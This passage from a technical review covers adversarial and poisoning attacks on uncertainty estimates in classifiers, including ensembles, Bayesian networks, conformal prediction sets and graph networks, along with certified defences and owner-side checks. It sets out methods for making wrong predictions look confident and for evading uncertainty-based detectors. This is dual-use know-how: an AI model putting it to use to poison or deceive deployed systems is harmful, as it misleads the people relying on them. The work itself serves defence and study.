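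Obadinma and colleagues also averaged the two networks' probabilities and attacked this ensemble with perturbations computed for the transformer alone. The PGD version lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.64, so averaging didn't prevent the damage. But the calibration error was only 0.048, and it can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. So the ensemble's accuracy must have been 0.69 or lower, although the networks scored 0.88 and 0.94 separately on clean images. The attack no longer preserved the predicted classes, and anyone monitoring accuracy would have noticed it.

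### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Before their poisoning work, Zeng and colleagues attacked out-of-distribution images at prediction time. Such images have no correct class, so the attacker finds the class with the highest predicted probability and changes the pixels in up to ten steps to raise that probability. These steps correspond to the backward steps of MC-AA.

They trained networks on MNIST and tested them on notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers. The system rejected every prediction with a confidence below 0.9. Two of the methods, DUE and SNGP, use Gaussian processes, which estimate uncertainty from how similar an input's features are to those of known examples. DUE also uses Monte Carlo sampling. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each method rejected.

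| Method | Letters, before and after | House numbers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 44%, 26% | 53%, 43% |
| DUQ | 98%, 78% | 100%, 72% |
| DUE | 69%, 1% | 95%, 81% |
| SNGP | 80%, 17% | 90%, 2% |

Sampling didn't protect DUE on the letters. The attacker gets a gradient through the sampling by writing each random draw as a function of the input and independent noise, as the network's owner does in training. DUE was much more robust on the house numbers, so its robustness on one dataset is weak evidence of its robustness on another.

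The ensemble seems to lose the least, but the comparison favours it because Zeng and colleagues attacked the ensembles with a single step and the other methods with ten. With a perturbation about four times as large, the ensemble rejected 76 per cent of the house-number images, more than before the attack. DUQ, attacked with the same larger perturbation in ten steps, rejected only 4 per cent. A large single step can overshoot the region where confidence is highest, and smaller steps might have avoided this. Galil and El-Yaniv also found that larger perturbations sometimes did less damage with ACE.

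### Using dropout uncertainty to build an attack

The spread of predictions across dropout passes can also help an attacker who wants to change the predicted class. In tests from 2022, researchers replaced the loss in FGSM with the variance of the class probabilities over 50 dropout passes, averaged over the classes, so that the attack moves the image in the direction that makes the passes disagree more. An iterative attack that alternates between this direction and the usual one worked best. The table shows how often three iterative attacks made the network misclassify an image it had classified correctly. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

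| Dataset | Loss only | Uncertainty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 82.56% | 76.09% | 85.14% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.96% | 84.83% | 90.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.44% | 86.77% | 91.06% |

The combined attack beat the loss-only attack by 7.2 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST, but by only 2.6 on MNIST and 1.6 on CIFAR-10. It takes a step along each gradient in every round, so part of the gain may come from taking more steps. The attack that used only dropout uncertainty did worse than the loss-only attack on two of the three datasets.

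Another variant is more relevant to someone who relies on the uncertainty estimates. Once the class has changed, the attacker lowers the variance so that the wrong prediction looks reliable. This succeeded less often, on 65, 72 and 83 per cent of the images. The variance can peak beyond the decision boundary, and if the attacker starts lowering it before the image reaches that peak, the image can return to its original class.

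### Attacking the average itself

Most attacks so far treat the estimate as the output of an ordinary network. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, instead attack the average over the posterior. The attacker needs only random draws from the model, so the method also works when the posterior has no closed form.

For a classifier, let μₖ(x′) be the averaged probability of class k for the altered input x′, and let Gₖ be the probability the attacker wants. The attacker minimises

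J(x′) = Σₖ ( μₖ(x′) − Gₖ )²

while keeping the Euclidean distance between x′ and x at or below ε. To raise the entropy for ten classes, every Gₖ is 0.1. The gradient is

∇J = 2 Σₖ ( μₖ(x′) − Gₖ ) ∇μₖ(x′)

and both factors are averages over the posterior. At each step, the attacker draws parameter settings θ, draws a class y from the model's prediction under each θ, and estimates ∇μₖ by averaging ∇ ln p(y | x′, θ) over all draws, counting zero whenever y isn't k. The attacker then moves x′ a little against the estimated gradient and, if necessary, brings it back within the allowed distance.

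The two factors need separate sets of draws, because reusing the same draws for both would bias the gradient. For example, suppose a quantity is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its average is 1, so the square of its average is also 1. Multiplying two independent draws gives 1 on average, but squaring a single draw gives 2.

Arce and colleagues also steer the whole predictive distribution towards a target by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This gradient contains a ratio,

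E_θ[∇p(y | x′, θ)] / E_θ[p(y | x′, θ)]

and a ratio of sample averages is biased even with separate draws. If p is 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, one divided by its average is 2, but one divided by a single draw is 5.6 on average. To remove the bias, the attacker starts from a small sample and adds corrections from samples two, four or more times as large, choosing the larger sizes less often and giving them more weight. The expected number of draws stays modest. If each doubling is 2^1.5 times less likely than the one before, it is about 2.2 times the smallest sample.

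Evasion requires less sampling than poisoning when the target is a Bayesian model. Changing a test input doesn't change the posterior, so the attacker can reuse one stored set of posterior samples for every step of the attack and every input.

### Digits, letters and the direction of the attack

Arce and colleagues tested both attacks on a Bayesian neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each, fitted to MNIST by variational inference. Before the attack, the digits mostly had low entropy and the notMNIST letters had higher entropy. The attacker raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the letters. With ε = 0.5, raising the digits' entropy made entropy almost useless for telling digits from letters. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 spread evenly over 784 pixels changes each pixel by 0.018, or between four and five brightness levels out of 255.

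They then mixed equal numbers of digits and letters and kept only the predictions with the lowest entropy. Without an attack, these were mostly digits and accuracy was high. After the attack, accuracy fell sharply at every cut-off. This is the same failure as in the four-image example, except that J, unlike ACE, has nothing that keeps each predicted class fixed. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from digits that the network now misclassifies.

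The attacks target the entropy of the averaged prediction. Pushing this entropy close to zero also pushes the mutual information close to zero. Raising it may raise the mutual information if the draws disagree more, but need not if each draw becomes less certain.

Both attacks had more difficulty lowering the entropy than raising it, perhaps partly because the estimate averages over draws. Suppose it uses 50 draws, each certain of one class. To bring the entropy down to 0.10 nats, the attacker has to make 49 of them predict the same class. The entropy is already at least 0.33 nats when five draws differ from the other 45, whichever classes those five predict.

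The experiment doesn't compare like with like, though, because it raised the entropy of digits and lowered that of letters. The query counts from Obadinma and colleagues are better evidence because they come from raising and lowering uncertainty on the same images. Lowering uncertainty isn't always hard, either, since SNGP went from rejecting 90 per cent of the house numbers to rejecting 2 per cent.

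In regression, raising the uncertainty can be nearly impossible. Arce and colleagues simulated 1,000 records with two independent features and used 700 of them for training. The variance of a prediction for input x is then about 1 + ‖x‖²/700, where the 1 is noise that does not depend on x. To quadruple the variance, an attacker would have to move x about 46 units from the centre, while nearly all the data lie within four. With only ten training records, the attacker would need to move it about 5.5 units. The estimate resists this attack because 700 records leave little uncertainty about the parameters, and the number of posterior draws does not affect this. The noise also keeps the variance from falling below 1, which limits an attacker who wants to lower it.

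Attackers who know less about the model get mixed results. On a wine-quality dataset, attackers who didn't know the network's architecture did almost as well as those who knew everything. In the simulated regression, an attacker with a different prior and a different sample of data failed to raise the variance at any perturbation size.

### What averaging costs the attacker

Averaging over samples makes the attack harder but doesn't protect the estimate. Monte Carlo dropout made it barely harder, because one ordinary pass gave the attacker a good enough direction. Ensembles made it harder than dropout did. If their gradients are unrelated, ten networks cut the effect of a small perturbation to about a third, but halving it again would take 40 networks. The attacker can offset that halving by doubling the perturbation, which needs no extra computation and may still be invisible. The owner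 has to run all 40 networks on every input, whether or not anyone has altered it.

An ensemble helps more when the attacker can't compute gradients for all its members, or when its members differ so much that the attack can't change their confidence without also changing the classes they predict. Work since 2025 has turned to defences. For example, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) models the attacker's behaviour as random. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found that several methods of training on attacked inputs kept more predictions correct under attack but made the uncertainty estimates a worse guide to the remaining errors.

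## Can tampering with uncertainty be detected or bounded?

Uncertainty is a poor detector of tampering, because an attacker who lowers the estimate also removes the warning. Bounds are more dependable. Some methods prove that a few altered records, or a small change to an input, can't change the output by more than a certain amount. For poisoned training data, however, the proven bounds on uncertainty still cover only a few altered records, while the attacks on image networks described earlier alter hundreds.

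### Uncertainty as a warning

In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) attacked four kinds of Bayesian network trained on MNIST, including one with Monte Carlo dropout. They averaged over 100 samples of the weights, both to make predictions and to compute the FGSM perturbation. As the perturbations grew, accuracy fell quickly, while entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio all rose. The variation ratio is the share of samples that don't predict the most common class, so it is 0.3 if 70 of the 100 samples agree. Uncertainty also rose when the perturbations came from a separate, ordinary network. Rawat and colleagues concluded that these measures could help detect attacked images.

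Random noise raised the uncertainty in much the same way, so high uncertainty could mean either an attack or a bad scan. One of the four networks was also very confident about two kinds of random noise that contained no digit.

Two years later, Subedar, Ahuja and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Probabilistic Models to Detect Data Poisoning Attacks*, tried the same idea on backdoors. They added a small pattern to some MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images and changed those images' labels to the next class. They then trained a Bayesian network on the poisoned data, drew 40 Monte Carlo samples for each test image, and used the mutual information to detect the pattern. A second detector, called DeepFeatures, models the distribution of the network's internal features for each class and flags images that fit poorly. It learns these distributions from clean images.

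The table gives the AUC for separating clean test images from backdoored ones.

| Dataset and detector | 10% backdoored images | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary network | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, Bayesian network | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| MNIST, DeepFeatures | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary network | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, Bayesian network | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
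| CIFAR-10, DeepFeatures | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian network did hardly better than chance on CIFAR-10. The main text makes the result look better because it reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which fell from 0.92 to 0.49 as the share of backdoored images rose from 10 to 50 per cent. Unlike the area under the ROC curve (AUC), this measure depends on the mix of clean and backdoored images. A random ranking would score about 0.9 and 0.5 if the test images had the same mix as the training images and clean images counted as positives.

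The failure makes sense because the network had already learned from thousands of images with the pattern and had little left to learn about them. DeepFeatures did better because it had a clean reference, but it wasn't tested against attacks designed to imitate clean features, such as feature-collision attacks.

Neither of these studies tested an attacker who wanted to keep the uncertainty low. In earlier work, Ledda and colleagues found that small perturbations could make an undefended network less uncertain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one. ACE similarly makes wrong predictions look the most reliable. A detector based on uncertainty can still catch attackers who care only about the predicted class, but low uncertainty is not evidence that an input is safe.

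MC-AA should also have a blind spot for inputs that lie deeper inside the wrong class than its largest perturbation can reach. In the earlier one-feature network, for example, an attacker could push an input from the other class to x = 0.5, where MC-AA assigns almost no uncertainty. Poisoning could have the same effect by moving the boundary instead of the input. This follows from how the score works, but there is no known test of it.

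### A set of classes with a promised success rate

Conformal prediction reports a set of classes that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90 per cent. A larger set means more uncertainty. The owner keeps some labelled examples out of training and uses them for calibration. Each example gets a score s(x, y) for its true class, such as the softmax probability. The set for a new input x is

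C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≥ τ }

where the threshold τ is one of the lowest calibration scores. With 99 calibration examples and a promised rate of 90 per cent, τ is the tenth-lowest score. If τ is 0.3 and the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration examples and the new input were equally likely to come in any order. The score for the new input's true class is then equally likely to take any of 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls below τ 10 per cent of the time. This rate holds even for an inaccurate network, though its prediction sets will be larger. The rate is an average over all inputs, so it can be lower for some kinds of input and higher for others.

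Poisoned calibration data can break the guarantee. If an attacker replaces the ten lowest-scoring examples with easy ones that score close to 1, the new threshold is what used to be the twentieth-lowest score, and the sets contain the true class only 80 per cent of the time. An attacker can also inflate the sets by giving ten examples labels to which the network assigns almost zero probability. The threshold then drops nearly to zero. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are useless because almost every class is in every set.

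*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) protects the coverage guarantee by using the lowest threshold that the clean data could have given. If an attacker may have altered three of the 99 examples, the seventh-lowest score is low enough, because the attacker can have raised at most three low scores. When the attacker can make only small changes to the features, the method can often use a higher threshold, which gives smaller sets. The method assumes that the attacker doesn't add or delete examples, and it doesn't prevent the attack that inflates the sets.

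Scholten and Günnemann point out that when training data are poisoned, conformal prediction's average coverage guarantee still holds if the calibration data remain clean and exchangeable with new inputs, because the same poisoned network scores both. An attacker who knows the calibration examples could still break the guarantee by making the network treat them differently from new inputs.

An attacker can change the prediction sets for chosen inputs even when overall coverage, the share of sets that contain the true class, barely changes. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, altering 2 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images shrank the average set for the targeted inputs from 2.0 classes to about 1.1, while the predicted classes and overall coverage mostly stayed the same. Three existing defences against poisoning raised the average set size only to between 1.2 and 1.3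 classes. Sets from a conformal method designed to withstand altered inputs also shrank by about half.

### Limiting each record to one vote

Reliable Prediction Sets (RPS), a method Scholten and Günnemann introduced in 2024, limits the influence of each training record. RPS divides the training data into parts and trains a separate classifier on each. It assigns each image to a part based on the sum of the image's pixel values, so adding or deleting one image doesn't move any of the others. A class's score depends on the share of classifiers that vote for it.

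Suppose the training data is split into 100 parts, with one classifier trained on each. Adding, deleting or relabelling one record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Altering an image can affect two parts, because its new pixel sum may move it to a different part. Three relabelled records and two altered images can therefore affect at most seven classifiers. If 60 had voted for "cat" and 30 for "dog", the worst result is 53 votes for "cat" and 37 for "dog".

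RPS also divides the calibration data into parts, computes a prediction set from each and keeps the classes that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and a promised rate of 90 per cent, a class must appear in at least 18 sets. An attacker would therefore have to poison at least five calibration records to remove a class that appears in all 22 sets, and at least 18 to add a class that appears in none.

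These are the results for CIFAR-10 with a promised rate of 90 per cent. The last column gives the share of sets from which an attacker provably can't remove any class.

| Data the attacker may poison | Number of parts | Average set size | Coverage on clean data | Sets protected against removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 0.94 | 90.2% | Over 93% with 4 poisoned records |
| Training | 100 | 3.18 | 90.7% | Over 34% with 4 |
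| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 3.41 | 92% | Over 31% with 3 of each |

An average size below 1 means that some sets are empty. RPS gives even stronger protection against added classes for calibration data, where more than 87 per cent of the sets are safe with 15 poisoned records. This fits the counting example, in which an attacker needs far more records to add a class than to remove one.

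Protecting the training data makes the final sets much less useful, because each of the 100 classifiers learns from only about 500 images. The classifiers are therefore less accurate and disagree more, and the sets contain about three of the ten classes on average. The guarantee also holds only if an attacker alters at most four of the 50,000 training images, while a 2 per cent attack would alter 1,000. RPS can't rule out an attack on a set without a guarantee, though such a set isn't necessarily vulnerable, because the proof assumes the worst possible poison.

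*Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on coverage when several organisations hold the data and some of them are malicious.

Several later papers deal with altered inputs instead of poisoned data. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, attack the calibration examples before computing the threshold. In their experiments, coverage changed steadily with the attack's strength, so the owner could adjust that strength to get the desired coverage on attacked inputs. Calibrating only on clean data can leave coverage well below the promised level. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage fell from the promised 90 per cent to 73.9 per cent when four models answered multiple-choice questions after seeing other answers that were all wrong.

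### Why graphs are harder to divide

Dividing a graph leaves too little information in each part. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided the labels of CoraML into 80 parts and trained a GCN on each. The combined predictions were about 40 per cent accurate, compared with 79 per cent for one GCN trained on all the labels. When they divided the links into more than 50 parts, each part had hardly any links left.

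The ST-GPA method fills in the missing information separately within each part. It first spreads the known labels along the links, then trains a network and adds that network's most confident predictions as further labels. It also links nodes that probably belong to the same class. In tests with three kinds of graph network, this raised accuracy on untampered data to about 80 per cent when protecting against poisoned labels, 76 per cent for poisoned links and 67 per cent for both.

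A network that ignores links is immune to poisoned links, so a guarantee against them is useful only if it protects more correct predictions than such a network makes. ST-GPA's guarantee did so on CoraML and PubMed. But the method relies on neighbours usually belonging to the same class, and predicting links takes too much computation on large graphs.

ST-GPA guarantees only the predicted class, but its share of votes could also serve as a confidence estimate that poisoning can change only by a limited amount. If each of r poisoned labels can change at most one of k votes, the share of votes for any class can change by at most r/k. With 80 votes and four poisoned labels, the limit is 0.05. This limit doesn't ensure that the share of votes is a good uncertainty estimate, and Gosch and colleagues didn't test whether it is.

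*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) gives an earlier guarantee that covers poisoned node features, including backdoors. The guarantee relies on a mathematical description of very wide networks, so it doesn't directly cover networks of ordinary width. No known method bounds the uncertainty of a graph network after someone has poisoned its training labels or links.

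### Bounding the calibration error

The confidences themselves can be bounded when an attacker alters inputs. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration Under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) build on randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the network's outputs for them. Similar inputs have largely overlapping ranges of noisy copies, so a small change to the input can change the combined result only by a limited amount. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies per input. Monte Carlo sampling is used here to limit an attack, rather than to estimate uncertainty or choose records to poison.

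Smoothing gives a lower bound lₙ and an upper bound uₙ on the confidence of each prediction n. Emde and colleagues use these to bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The worst case for N predictions is

(1/N) · [ Σ over correct predictions (1 − lₙ)² + Σ over wrong predictions uₙ² ]

A correct prediction with a confidence of 0.9 and a wrong one with 0.6 together have a Brier score of 0.185. If an attacker lowers the first confidence to 0.8 and raises the second to 0.75, the score rises to 0.301.

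The expected calibration error is harder to bound than the Brier score. Errors within a bin can cancel out, so the worst case also depends on which bin each prediction falls into. Emde and colleagues search for the worst case numerically, but the search can miss it, so they get an estimate rather than a proven bound like the one for the Brier score.

They also fine-tuned networks on inputs chosen to damage calibration. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 1.0, this lowered the estimated worst-case calibration error from 0.56 to 0.47. The improvement was much smaller for tiny perturbations and marginal on ImageNet.

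These bounds apply only when smoothing can also guarantee the predicted class. At a perturbation size of 1.0, the method could guarantee that only 35 to 38 per cent of all predictions were correct. The method also takes the trained network as given, so a network that has learned false confidence from poisoned data could pass the test easily, because its confidence might be both wrong and very stable.

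### How far adversarial training helps

Adversarial training, the standard defence against misclassification, alters inputs during training to fool the network and teaches it to classify them correctly. Ledda and colleagues asked whether it also protects uncertainty estimates. They tested 15 publicly available adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 and eight for ImageNet. For each of 8,000 images per dataset, they searched for the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce within a fixed perturbation size. They call the difference the uncertainty span.

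The average span for CIFAR-10 was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats, excluding one network with unreliable gradients. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.30 nats, so an attacker could still move the uncertainty across 15 to 40 per cent of its range. For ImageNet, the figures were 20 to 33 per cent.

Part of the protection comes from making the network less confident in the first place. For two classes, Ledda and colleagues show that adversarial training changes the ideal probability from z to

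z − β(2z − 1)

where β measures how far an attacker can move the probability. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network outputs 0.74. This derivation assumes unlimited data and training that reaches an equilibrium, but the experiments agree with its direction. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks were underconfident. The one with the narrowest reliable span was also the most underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.39 before any attack.

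All 23 networks were adversarially trained, so that experiment can't show how much this helped compared with ordinary training. Emde and colleagues provide that comparison, and the table gives the calibration error before and after the most damaging of their four attacks, none of which changed the predicted classes.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
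| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.031, 0.188 | 0.207, 0.256 |
| ImageNet, 2/255 | 0.037, 0.472 | 0.090, 0.135 |

Adversarial training greatly reduced the damage on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it made the calibration error more stable but much larger. The adversarially trained network was worse calibrated before the attack than the ordinary network was after it. An owner would have to recalibrate the network before using its confidences, and this table doesn't show how well the recalibrated network would resist an attack.

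Unfamiliar images remain a weakness. Ledda and colleagues tested six of the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs from ten classes absent from their training data, and used the attack to lower the entropy of the networks' predictions on these photographs. Before the attack, all six networks separated new classes from familiar ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.84. Afterwards, five had an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. The sixth network's AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.35, so its uncertainty was usually lower for new classes than for familiar ones. This network had one of the highest accuracies on ordinary test images.

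These experiments measured entropy, so they don't show how well adversarial training protects the mutual information of a Bayesian network. They also used clean training data. One of the three defences in the conformal poisoning experiment was a form of adversarial training adapted to poisoning. With this defence, the attack still shrank the prediction sets by 39 per cent, instead of 46.

### Checks an owner can run

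The most useful first step is to keep a labelled test set that was not handled by the same people as the training data. The owner can use it to measure calibration, the AUC for detecting errors, and the share of predictions above the review threshold, and repeat the measurements after each retraining. If the system uses conformal prediction, the measurements should also include its coverage and average set size. The test set should include some out-of-distribution inputs.

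Measuring average coverage will miss a narrow attack. With 1,000 trusted examples and a true coverage of 90 per cent, the measured coverage will usually lie between 88 and 92 per cent. If an attacker reduced coverage to zero for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the inputs, overall coverage would fall by only 0.9 points. The owner therefore needs enough examples from each important group to check its coverage separately. A clean test set won't reveal a backdoor either.

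A sudden change in calibration needs investigation, but withdrawing the model automatically could be a mistake. Emde and colleagues point out that an attacker may damage a model's calibration precisely to make its owner withdraw it.

Retraining on subsets can help locate the cause. If the data come from ten suppliers, the owner can train ten networks, leaving out a different supplier each time. If nine networks are confident about a doubtful input and one is not, the supplier left out of that one's training data is the first to investigate. Confidence also varies between training runs, so the owner should train each version several times. Dividing the data by supplier works better here than the random-looking division in RPS, which would scatter one supplier's poison across many parts.

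The owner can then look for individual records with a large effect on the uncertainty. For a Bayesian model, the owner can use the same covariance calculation that helps an attacker choose records, with the entropy for a suspicious input as the quantity of interest. For deep networks, the attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* estimates, without retraining the network, how replacing training records would change the weights. An owner could use the same kind of estimate to rank records, then remove the highest-ranked ones and retrain to see whether the uncertainty changes. The owner should recalculate the ranking after each round of removals.

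None of these rankings can find a record that an attacker has deleted. To detect deletions, the owner has to compare the training set with the original source, record by record if possible. A search for exact duplicates will find records that an attacker has copied unchanged, but some datasets also contain legitimate duplicates.
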